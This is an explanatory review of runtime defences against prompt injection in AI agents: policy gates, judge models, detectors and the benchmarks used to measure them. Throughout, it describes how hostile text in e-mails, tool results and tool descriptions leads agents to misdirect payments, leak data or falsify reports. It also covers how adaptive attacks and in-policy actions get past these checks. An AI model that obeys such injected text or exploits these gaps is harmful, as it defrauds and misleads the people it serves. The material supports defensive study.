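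4. After a grant, the agent has to propose the call again, and the controller checks the actual values.

For example, a user may ask an agent to reply to an e-mail and attach a named file from a cloud drive. If the first list omits the search for that file, the judge can permit the search. ToolFence also saves the general form of each permission, without the values, for later tasks. This halves the number of judge calls, but one overly broad grant could be reused.

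Li and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks with four agent models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows the results for Qwen3-max, first without a defence and then with ToolFence.

| Benchmark and attack | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: hostile text in tool results | 21.2% to 0.0% | 66.3% to 64.3% | 55.2% to 62.1% |
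| ASB: hostile text in tool results and stored memory | 40.2% to 4.2% | 71.5% to 67.2% | 46.3% to 48.4% |
| MCPTox: hostile tool descriptions | 38.1% to 6.1% | 67.2% to 65.4% | 43.4% to 56.2% |
| AgentLAB: instructions spread over several records | 76.3% to 29.4% | 62.4% to 61.1% | 35.1% to 50.3% |

ToolFence preserved the agent's usefulness well. On AgentDojo, CaMeL also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks. ToolFence was much faster than CaMeL. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, episodes averaged 10.3 seconds with ToolFence, 81.7 with CaMeL and 6.3 without a defence.

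AgentLAB's attacks spread their instructions over search results, e-mails and calendar entries until the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task, and the judge may then approve a permission that is too broad. Between 20.1% and 38.3% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the agent model. All four benchmarks used fixed attack texts, which nobody adjusted to deceive ToolFence's judge. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against fixed attacks.

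Another test removed parts of the system one at a time, with Llama3.3-70B as the agent on ASB.

| Version | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Judge on every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| Full ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| Without checks on argument values | 45.0% | 24.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
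| Without grants by the judge | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

The judge alone did nearly as well as the full system but took twice as long to run. It had some help from code, which can add labels to its prompt showing whether each argument came from the user, a tool or the agent. Within the full system, the fixed checks on argument values accounted for much of the protection against attacks, and the permissions the judge granted mainly helped the agent finish its tasks.

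### A judge that may only refuse

A compromise is to let the judge refuse calls that the fixed rules permit, but never permit calls that they refuse. A call then runs only if both permit it, so even an attacker who fully controlled the judge could not get through a call that the rules forbid. The fraudulent e-mail claiming that the supplier has changed banks might lead the judge to permit the payment, but the account check would still block it.

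Google's policies, for example, supplement a company's access controls but can't override them. *MasDrift* (2026) applies a similar principle when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent may receive the same or narrower permissions, but never wider ones.

The guarantee covers only what the fixed rules enforce. If a company permits every payment below 5,000 euros and relies on the judge model to spot the bad ones, one wrong verdict can send money to a thief. Administrators may be tempted to loosen the rules this way once a judge is in place, but they should write them as if the judge will approve everything.

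This arrangement makes the agent somewhat less useful, because the judge can't approve a legitimate call that the rules' author didn't foresee. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of the loss. Without the judge's grants, ToolFence's agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack instead of 44.3%, while attack success fell by only 0.3 percentage points. That version had no judge during the task, so it doesn't directly test a judge that can only refuse calls. Adding such a judge could block more attacks, but it would also wrongly refuse some legitimate calls.

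Even a low rate of wrong refusals adds up over a long task. If a judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, as Anthropic's classifier did, and the errors are independent, a task with 50 such calls has a 1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Anthropic's agent usually finds another way after a refusal, so most of these errors cause a retry and don't end the task. An attacker could also try to provoke refusals, for instance with text that makes the judge reject genuine invoices. That would delay payments but couldn't redirect them.

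Other designs let the judge permit more. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), tools that change data stay blocked until a model decides that the policy's conditions are met, so a wrong verdict can directly unblock them. *APPA* (2026) lets a judge authorise exceptions, but only within limits declared in advance and for one call at a time. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model labels each call, for example by whether its arguments match the user's request, and fixed rules turn the labels into a verdict. An auditor can then see which rule applied, but a wrong label can still cause a call to be wrongly permitted. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a judge that considers each call alone and never raises a false alarm cannot detect violations that appear only when several runs are compared.

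The more harm a wrong approval could do, the less a judge should be allowed to approve. For the accounts assistant, the company could let a judge grant a missing permission to look up an open invoice, since a mistake would expose little as long as the data stays inside the company. For payments, the judge should only be able to refuse. It could catch the payment to V-102 that the account check misses, and a payment that the rules don't cover would still go to a person or fail.

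## How do the gates compare with prompt-based defences in tests?

Most of the tests so far compared one gate with another or with no defence, so they don't show how a policy gate compares with a prompt-based defence, which relies on the acting model to resist hostile text. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested both kinds of defence on the same tasks, with the same attacks and scoring.

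The test environment has 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools. Five of the tools only read data, such as e-mails, files or web pages. The other seven have side effects, such as sending an e-mail, running a command or changing a setting on industrial equipment. In each attack, hostile text in something the agent reads is meant to add a harmful call or alter the next planned one.

One program scores every run by comparing each executed call, in canonical form, with what the user's request authorised. It uses no information from any defence. Two of the researchers, one of whom had written the scoring rule, labelled 200 attack episodes by hand to record whether the model had proposed the attacker's call. Their labels matched the program's in 96% to 100% of cases.

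### Four versions of the policy gate

The researchers built four policy gates of increasing strength and counted how many of 33 attack variants each gate's code would let through. All 33 achieve the attacker's goal if nothing stops them.

| Policy gate | What it checks | Variants admitted, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | The name of the tool | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | The arguments as well, with basic comparisons | 18 |
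| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, with code that also handles disguised values | 6 |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether this task needs this action, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 |

The tool allow-list is weak for the same reason as in the invoice example. The drop from 18 to 6 is more surprising, because both gates check arguments and differ mainly in code quality. A company with sensible rules can still admit more than half of these variants if its code makes careless comparisons.

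### Runs with two real models

Aljumaily and colleagues then used two small models with public weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. They ran each pairing of model and defence through 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones. Here an attack succeeds only if the attacker's goal is carried out, so a model's unprompted mistakes don't count. "Tasks" means ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

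| Defence | Successful attacks, 1.5B | Successful attacks, 7B | Tasks, 1.5B | Tasks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Warning, with outside text marked | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Outside text marked, plus a detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
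| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Task-bound permissions, marking and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

With task-bound permissions in place, the two models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, nearly as often as with no defence, but the gate admitted only 1.3% and 7.7% of the attacks. The protection therefore came from the gate, not from a change in the models' behaviour.

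The best prompt-based combination marked text from outside and used the same model, with different instructions, to detect hostile passages. With this combination, the models proposed the attacker's call in only 12% and 0% of episodes. For the larger model, it stopped more attacks than the strongest gate and did not reduce the number of completed tasks.

That result holds for fixed attack texts that nobody had adjusted to get past the detector. In a small test in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), a detector that had stopped all 16 attacks let through 5 of them after the attacker adapted. That test used a different model and detector, but it is a good reason not to assume that the rate here would stay at 0%.

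The effects of prompt-based defences also varied more between models. A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference to the smaller model but cut successful attacks on the larger one by 31 percentage points. A company would need to repeat such measurements whenever it changed its model.

All 14 attacks that passed the strongest gate came from one task, writing a report on the pressure in a plant. The hostile text led the agent to report normal pressure when the figures showed otherwise. The user had authorised the report, so no rule forbade writing it. This is an in-policy attack, a harmful action that breaks none of the installed rules. Twelve of the 14 came from the larger model, which falsified the report in all 12 of its episodes on this task.

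The gates also helped the smaller model when it was not under attack. With no defence, it made unauthorised changes by mistake in 40% of these episodes. Task-bound permissions blocked these changes, and task completion rose from 50% to 71%.

Simple and hardened argument checks performed almost equally in these runs because the models didn't write the same harmful value in different ways. The difference between the two checks matters against an attacker who varies how the value is written.

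The comparison favours the strongest gate, because its permissions are identical to the list of authorised actions that the scorer uses. Its low attack rate is therefore partly a result of how the test was set up. A real company's rules would have gaps and errors. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. In 13% of the smaller model's attack episodes, the run ended in output that the software couldn't interpret, which may hide further attacks.

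### Simulated attackers and reviewers

Aljumaily and colleagues tested persistent, adaptive attackers and human approval in a simulation, not in the real runs. The simulation used working code for the tools, gates and scorer, but formulas in place of the model and the human reviewer.

In the simulation, the model is more likely to obey stronger attacks, and prompt-based defences weaken with each attempt. Under these assumptions, an attacker with 25 attempts always defeated every prompt-based defence, but succeeded in 85% of campaigns against simple argument checks, 31% against hardened ones and 8% against task-bound permissions.

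The 100% figure against prompt-based defences deserves little weight because tests on real models contradicted the assumptions behind it. Across six supposed levels of attack strength, Qwen2.5-1.5B obeyed half the time at the third level but at most 4.2% of the time at the three higher levels. In estimates for ten attempts based on the real runs, the detector combination still stopped every attack on the larger model. With the warning alone, estimated attack success after ten attempts was 91% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger.

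The gates' results depend less on how the model behaves. When the researchers replaced assumed obedience rates with measured ones, the attack success rate against task-bound permissions stayed at 7.7% after ten attempts. Missing rules mattered more, as average harm with a fully compromised model rose from 0.69 on a ten-point scale under complete rules to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being absent.

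The simulated reviewer initially catches 90% of harmful requests, then becomes less reliable with fatigue and repeated requests. It performs better than Anthropic's paid testers did, but when human review was the only defence, a compromised model that kept asking still obtained a severe action in every episode. Limiting the model to one approval request per episode reduced this to 17.3% of episodes, but also lowered ordinary task completion from 99.5% to 95.4%.

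With task-bound permissions in place, requiring human approval only for severe actions had no further benefit, because the gate had already blocked the harmful ones. Reviewing milder actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 and required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. These results give a reason to set a fixed limit on approval requests, but no people took part in the tests, so the figures do not estimate how well human reviewers perform.

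### Live accounts and 2026 models

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested more recent models in a more realistic setting. They installed the agent framework OpenClaw on a virtual machine and gave it working e-mail, chat and web access, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The accounts were the researchers' own. They tested 169 attacks intended to make the agent leak private information, disable the firewall, run hostile code or transfer money.

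With no added defence, attacks succeeded between 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. All 15 attacks through group chats worked on all five models. Zhao and colleagues traced this partly to OpenClaw, which gives messages from any group member the same label as the user's own before passing them to the model. A better model may not fix this, because the software has already mislabelled the sender.

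The researchers then added two layers of defence. The first searches incoming text for known signs of prompt injection. The second is a policy gate that allows a call, blocks it or sends it to a person, based on the tool, its arguments and whether the agent has read untrusted text. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.2% to 0%.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers had written seven of the rules for the resources in the benchmark, and they tested the defence with only one model. They also counted an attack as stopped if the gate sent the call to a person, so the 0% holds only if the person would have refused. Both layers were active, so the result doesn't show how much the policy gate contributed.

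The defence rarely interrupted ordinary work. In 123 tasks from another benchmark, the agent made 899 calls. The gate sent eight of them to a person and blocked one. That is 1% of calls, but up to 7% of tasks if each interruption fell in a different task. Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions where an agent handles more sensitive resources, since their custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in these tasks.

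### Delay and false refusals

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) measured the delay of a similar check. Aegis holds each call, extracts all the text from its arguments and compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks, such as commands hidden in a database query. It then applies the operator's rules.

On a local installation, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would hardly notice the delay, because a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to reply. A gateway elsewhere on a network would add travel time, and a call that needs human approval can wait up to five minutes.

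Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own collection. It also wrongly stopped 6 of 500 ordinary calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that joined conditions with "or", a pattern that resembles a common attack. The rate could therefore be much higher for an agent that writes many such queries, and might be zero for one that never queries a database.

The 48 attacks also provide little evidence about permission checks. The payment to the account ending in 99 contains no hidden command, and none of Aegis's attack patterns concerns who owns an account, so the company would still need its account check.

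Gates that use a language model to write or update their rules need many more model calls. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent, one such gate, needed about 15 times as many calls as an undefended agent.

### The limits of AgentDojo

Many of the results come from the AgentDojo benchmark, which makes different defences easier to compare but means that these results all share its weaknesses. The benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes the attacks and defences it included as relatively simple.

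Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds. The average task takes about 3.5 steps. The documents also contain few legitimate instructions, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. A defence can therefore score well by fixing the plan at the start, or by ignoring every instruction in those documents, and still be useless for much real work.

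Some test cases can't be completed however well the defence works. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack text has replaced the information in the bill. Such cases make the benchmark understate how useful the defence is under attack.

AgentDyn's 60 tasks, which average 7.1 steps, all require replanning. The results below are for GPT-4o.

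| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Outside text marked | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI, a detector | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL and ProtectAI have the best figures in the right-hand column, but agents using them completed no tasks, and a defence that refused every call would produce the same figures.

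Li and colleagues think that training a model to resist attacks may be more practical. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded. It is based on a different model from the others in the table, so the comparison isn't exact. It was also weak against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. Still, the result is a serious reason to doubt gates that stop most legitimate work.

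### Why one figure is not enough

A test should report attack success, harm, task completion and false refusals separately, because a good result on one can hide a bad result on another.

A misleading note and a stolen payment count equally towards the attack success rate. In the simulation with a compromised model, attacks on the tool allow-list succeeded in 92% of episodes, and 62% of episodes included a severe action. With task-bound permissions, 23% of attacks succeeded and none was severe. Harm scores depend on judgement, though. Aljumaily and colleagues rated each tool rather than the content of each call, so a false pressure report scores 3 out of 10, like any other unauthorised file. The plant's operator might rate it much higher.

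Task completion and false refusals also measure different things. An agent can complete a task after several wrong refusals if it finds another route, and the delay appears only in the refusal count. A task can also fail without any refusal because the model makes a mistake, as often happened in the tests of CXI. A company needs both figures to know whether to improve its rules or its model.

The attack's success rate without a defence also matters. In *AutoDojo*, the standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any product tested on that model would appear to stop nearly every attack.

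### External checks under adaptive attack

*AutoDojo* is the broadest adaptive test of external checks so far, covering ten defences and five models. An automated search revises each attack based only on which earlier attempts succeeded.

Detectors were much less effective than they had appeared. On GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose from 0.0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI. Progent, ROPE and DRIFT did better, with attack success at or below 11% even for the tasks where the user left most to the agent. DRIFT fixes a plan and then uses a model to judge departures from it.

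The detectors did worst on those open-ended tasks. When a user asked the agent to do whatever a document required, 54.2% of attacks got past PIGuard, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the whole task. In an open-ended task, hostile text can look like ordinary content, and a detector that searches for suspicious instructions finds none.

DRIFT shows the weakness of putting a model back into the decision. The adaptive search more than doubled the attack success rate against it on every model reported, for example from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT also reduced ordinary task completion by 18 percentage points on that model, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points on AgentDojo. The *AutoDojo* team includes designers of ROPE and DRIFT, so only the Progent result is fully independent.

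Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent again, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, and averaged the results over three runs. Progent reduced successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack text aimed at its rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this text may have been less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work for a company that develops security tools for agents, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

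There is much less evidence on leading models. *AutoDojo* tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro only with no defence and with the detector PIGuard, so its results don't show how a policy gate would perform with that model. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 8.2% of the time, and the detector reduced ordinary task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%.

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports an enforcement step that cut the attack success rate from 47.3% to 2.5% across GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku. With Grok-4, the rate fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%, because the model rarely produced a safety flag that the software could read. A check that relies on the acting model to report a problem does not count as outside the model here, even if other software enforces the result.

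Better models do not remove the need for such tests. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Repetition helped the attacker a great deal, though less than it would have if the attempts were independent, which would give about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

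No published test appears to combine a leading 2026 model, a policy gate with written rules and a strong adaptive attacker. For their next study, Narisetty and colleagues propose a particularly demanding version of this test, in which the attacker may use only actions that the rules already permit.

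## What harm is possible when every call passes both gates?

An agent can do damage using only calls that the rules permit. When Aljumaily and colleagues attacked their strongest gate, every successful attack led the agent to save a false report in the place where reports belong. Other failures come from combinations of calls, permitted destinations, routes around the gate, faulty rules and altered tools. Better rules help with some of these failures, but others require a person with independent knowledge, or control over software outside the gate.

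### False content in a permitted field

Suppose the accounts assistant can also attach notes to invoices for the finance director. The fraudulent e-mail leads it to write "Supplier confirmed the new account by phone" on V-101's invoice, although nobody has phoned the supplier. The call passes both gates because the invoice exists, the assistant is allowed to write notes, and the text is short enough.

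Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking cannot reduce this kind of in-policy attack, because a true note and a false one can have the same length, author and destination, so a check on those properties cannot tell them apart. Catching the false note requires knowing whether the phone call took place, and the tool call does not contain that information. Their other example is a permitted e-mail whose body contains a phishing link, which leads to a fake page that steals passwords.

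The best remedy is to let the model write less. If a company keeps a log of calls to suppliers, trusted code can fill in the line about phone confirmation from that log and leave only the comments to the model. A plant's reporting tool could copy the pressure from the sensor. The company or plant then has to protect its log or sensor, which is easier than judging whether a sentence is true.

If no such record exists, a person can review what the agent writes after it has read untrusted text. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, such reviews helped only if they covered minor actions such as saving a file, because the remaining attacks used those actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers usually recognise a harmful call, but a real reviewer who reads the false note without checking the phone log has no reason to reject it.

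A language model can also compare the text with its source. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine whose rules can use a model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an e-mail faithfully summarises a document. The paper presents this as a best-effort measure. The check could catch a summary that contradicts the document, but not a false document.

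### Permitted calls that do harm together

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a leak that can happen without an attacker. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. If the file contains a private key for a cloud service, the agent publishes the key too. The developer requested both steps, and each is normally harmless. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

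Researchers replayed recorded sessions with different protections in place. A sandbox with fixed rules around all the tools allowed the agent to publish the project whether or not its configuration file contained a key. Cutting off the network would have stopped the leak, but also all ordinary publishing. The researchers' own prototype applies a new policy to each call. Once the session contains sensitive data, it can hide the configuration file from the publishing command or block that command's network access. It stopped the leak and allowed publishing when the file contained no key.

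This is a preliminary result from three scenarios, and the test assumed that another component supplied the right policy for each call. It shows that software can enforce such a rule once something has identified the key as secret, but not how reliably software can identify secrets.

#### Three payments of 4,900 euros

The accounts assistant's rules have a similar weakness, because they check each payment separately against the 5,000-euro limit. A daily limit of 10,000 euros adds a second condition:

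```
permit only if
    amount <= 5000
    and paid_today + amount <= 10000
```

Suppose the assistant proposes three payments of 4,900 euros on the same day, each to a registered account.

| Payment | Total before | Total after | 5,000-euro rule | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4,900 | Permits | Permits |
| Second | 4,900 | 9,800 | Permits | Permits |
| Third | 9,800 | 14,700 | Permits | Denies |

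The gate must keep the total where the model can't change it, and the total must cover every session and agent that can pay from the company's account. The gate must also add each amount to the total before the payment runs. Otherwise, if the second and third calls arrived together, the gate would check both against a total of 4,900 euros and let both through. If a payment times out, its amount should stay in the total until the bank confirms that the money has not left the account.

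A daily limit reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it, since 9,800 euros have already been sent by the time the gate refuses. Adam and colleagues point out that a late refusal can also leave a task half finished. They suggest treating all the calls for one request as a transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does. For payments, the company could have the assistant prepare a batch and check the total before sending any of it.

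#### Agenra's quotas

*Agenra* gives each permission a quota. In its main example, an agent may send Alice a public summary of a confidential report only once. The user and the application each have a list of permissions, and a call must fit both lists. The core of the system runs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. The researchers proved, among other things, that the agent can't exceed a permission's quota.

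These quotas count attempts within one task, not euros. A quota of two payments, each capped at 5,000 euros, would limit each task to 10,000 euros and block the third payment of 4,900 euros. But it would also block a third payment of 50 euros, and the next task would start with a fresh quota. The system has no timed reset, so a daily limit would need extra code.

Quotas also make rules harder to change safely. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once, and its second lets it delete file A once. The gate uses the first matching permission that has quota left. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. A task that deletes A and then B used to work but now fails, because deleting A uses up the widened permission. The agent can also delete A twice, which the old rules did not allow.

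*Agenra* includes a check for lost workflows of this kind. The researchers wrote 51 rule changes to test it. The check approved all 21 that preserved every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. But an approved change can still be unsafe. The check approved raising the sending quota from one to two, which let the agent send the report a second time.

The evidence from live agents is weaker. In one series, fixed attacks made an unprotected Qwen model send the confidential report in 15 of 20 episodes. Agenra and a simple hand-written guard each reduced the number to zero. In trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard. These trials don't show that the proved core stops more attacks than good ordinary code, so the case for it depends on its coverage of situations that nobody has tested.

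The proofs also don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and passes on the calls, and they assume that the system handles one call at a time. Protection depends, too, on the application's developers correctly declaring what each tool does and where its data comes from.

#### AgentCap's forbidden combinations

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires an agent to obtain a signed token before each call. A token covers one action, expires quickly and allows a fixed number of uses. The policy can also forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together in one session, such as access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages outside the company. The policy engine refuses to issue a token that would complete a forbidden combination.

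In a controlled test, AgentCap blocked both forbidden combinations tested. On AgentDojo, the whole system reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, while ordinary task completion fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Those figures reflect several checks at once, including one on the source of each argument, so they don't show how much blocking forbidden combinations contributed. The researchers ran each setting only once. Gao also worked on Agenra, so the two projects are not fully independent.

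AgentCap's guarantee depends on a correct policy, correct labels for data sources, safe signing keys and the absence of any route around the gate. The published rule forbids an agent from holding certain pairs of tokens at the same time, but data stays in the model's input after the token for reading it has expired, so a company would want the ban to last for the rest of the session. Forbidding pairs is also imprecise. A rule that stopped an agent from both copying configuration files and publishing projects would prevent the leak that Adam and colleagues describe, but it would also block every harmless project set up in the same way.

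#### Rules about sequences

Tiffany and colleagues write rules that specify which sequences of calls are allowed, which is more precise than listing allowed tools. If a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week, a list of tools would let the agent pay any amount to anyone. Their policy requires the agent to read the transaction history first. The agent may then pay only a sender in last week's records, and only an amount recorded there.

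The researchers examined whether each policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, even if the agent were fully hijacked. This is a stricter test than counting how often attacks succeed against a particular model. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out only 62% to 85%, which was still about twice as many as a list of tools did, and agents completed almost as many tasks as without the policies. A language model writes each policy from the user's request, so a vague request produces a broad policy.

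### Data leaving through a permitted destination

The accounts assistant is allowed to e-mail supplier V-101 about its invoices. If the message includes another supplier's prices, the address is correct but the company has leaked confidential data. Surapani and colleagues give a similar example of an e-mail that passes every type check but contains customer data from a different task.

Lists of permitted internet domains have the same weakness. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype can't distinguish reading a social media post from publishing one, because both requests go to the same domain. It therefore has to block some harmless requests when the agent holds sensitive data.

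A tool can also send data without any instruction from the model to do so. Adam and colleagues based one of their tests on a leak reported in the agent framework OpenClaw, whose diagnostics feature exported data without first removing the sensitive parts. They altered a file-writing tool so that it also reported its own name and the length of each text to an outside service. The tool's description mentioned only the file. The sandbox with fixed rules let this traffic through. The researchers' analysis of the tool's code found the hidden network connection, and their policy then blocked the tool for confidential projects.

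Narrower tools offer some protection, since a company can permit "read_post" without permitting "publish_post". Confidentiality labels can stop an e-mail that draws on another supplier's records, if the software tracks the data correctly. Trusted code can also write routine messages from a template that contains only the fields this supplier may receive. A compromised agent could still leak information by encoding it in the timing or order of permitted calls, which Tiffany and colleagues don't try to prevent.

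### Actions that never reach the gate

Tiffany and colleagues, Suresh and Gao, and *Agenra* all assume that every tool call goes through their gate. Code that calls a tool directly breaks this assumption. *Agenra* keeps the agent away from the rules by controlling which Python objects the agent can use, but this doesn't contain an agent that can run arbitrary Python code in the same process. Such an agent needs a separate sandbox.

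Keeping the payment key at the enforcement point closes the most direct route around the gate, and the company can also block the agent's other network connections. Comparing the bank statement with the gate's log each day would then reveal any payment that still bypassed the gate, since every payment should have a matching permit. The company would find out only after the money had gone, but it could prevent a repeat.

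Some harmful output involves no tool call. In the tests by Suresh and Gao, some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were meant only to change the agent's written answer. The accounts assistant could tell a clerk that V-101 has confirmed its new bank and that the vendor register needs updating. If the clerk believes this and enters the account ending in 99, the next payment will pass both gates. The company therefore also needs a rule that staff phone a supplier, on a number already in the register, before changing its account.

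Hostile text can also lead an agent to do nothing. Tiffany and colleagues note that their engine doesn't intervene in this case because there is no unauthorised call to stop. If an e-mail leads the assistant to ignore a genuine invoice, the company may miss the payment deadline. A separate program that lists overdue invoices would reveal the omission.

### A wrong or outdated rule

A gate can apply a rule exactly as written and still permit the wrong call. *NOMOS*, which turns written company policies into checks, describes one check that was meant to find unknown recipients by reading a field called "recipient". Without a safeguard, the system attached this check to tools that lacked that field, including an e-mail tool whose field was called "recipients". The safeguard compares the fields a rule reads with those a tool declares. In the tests, it corrected one rule in each group of tasks.

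Automated analysis can find some contradictions in a policy before it takes effect. Suresh and Gao found that their customer-service policy made it impossible to delete a customer because its requirements for that action conflicted. Gaps are harder to find. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because nobody had marked an argument as sensitive or labelled a field as untrusted. The researchers had written these policies from the tool and task descriptions and did not change them after seeing the results. A careful company could easily make similar omissions.

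In another test, *Agenra* made 67 systematic changes to policies. Seven of the altered policies permitted a forbidden action and 24 prevented useful work; two did both. Since users rarely report a rule that permits too much, administrators should test calls that the gate should refuse as well as those it should permit.

Analyzing the rules can't show that a record is out of date. Suppose vendor V-101 sells part of its business, and the account ending in 11 now belongs to the buyer. The vendor register still lists that account for V-101, so a payment there satisfies every rule and goes to the wrong company. Each record needs an owner who regularly confirms that it is still correct.

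### A tool that has changed since approval

People write rules for a tool based on what it does at the time. If a later version of a file-writing tool also sends usage statistics, the old rule permits that too. Surapani and colleagues describe three ways a tool's description can mislead. Someone may write the description to manipulate the model, it may omit important effects, or the code may change while the description stays the same.

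The gate may depend on a tool's description as much as the model does. In one test of *Agenra*, a tool that performed several actions at once declared fewer effects than it had, and the gate allowed a deletion that the declaration did not mention. Descriptions can also contain hostile text. Li and colleagues, who built ToolFence, point out that this text reaches the agent with the list of tools, before any tool has run, so a filter that examines only tool results will miss it.

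Surapani and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the tool's identity, version and source, and to a digest of its schema. If any of these changes, the company should review the policy again. This would catch the widened schemas that Ameur and colleagues found on public servers. But the schema's digest stays the same if only the tool's code changes. For a tool on its own computers, the company can also compute a digest of the program.

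A tool on someone else's server is harder to check. Adam and colleagues propose that the tool's developer run an automatic analysis that lists the tool's effects. The server's hardware would then prove that the server is running the analysed program, a method known as remote attestation. They have built the analysis only for tools written in Rust, and they expect more false refusals with Python and JavaScript, which many tools are written in. The analysis also doesn't cover databases or web services that a tool uses. If a supplier won't provide such proof, the company can still limit the data and credentials it gives the tool.

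### The two largest gaps

Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of existing mechanisms against seven requirements for controlling agents. They identified runtime enforcement and limits on combined actions as the main gaps. Work on the two is at very different stages.

Several research systems already check calls before they run, but runtime enforcement still needs deployment and a common standard. Nothing yet ensures that every call in every agent framework passes through an independent check. A company that controls its own software can close much of this gap by removing any route to its tools that bypasses the check.

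Limits on combined actions were the only requirement for which no family of mechanisms rated better than "partial". The reviewers are mainly concerned with what an agent can infer by combining information. An agent that can read a person's calendar, location, e-mail and contacts may infer a relationship that none of these sources discloses. Each lookup may be permitted, and the number of lookups doesn't indicate what the agent has learned. The reviewers found no mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information to what its task requires.

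The ratings apply to the literature the reviewers examined and involve judgement. The two assessors initially disagreed on nine of the 70. Agenra and AgentCap show that software can limit combinations that someone has listed in advance, such as a second send or a forbidden pair of permissions. Neither measures what an agent could infer from everything it has read. For payments, a company can already enforce a limit on the running total. For personal data, it is safer to give each task its own session, with access only to the sources that task needs.
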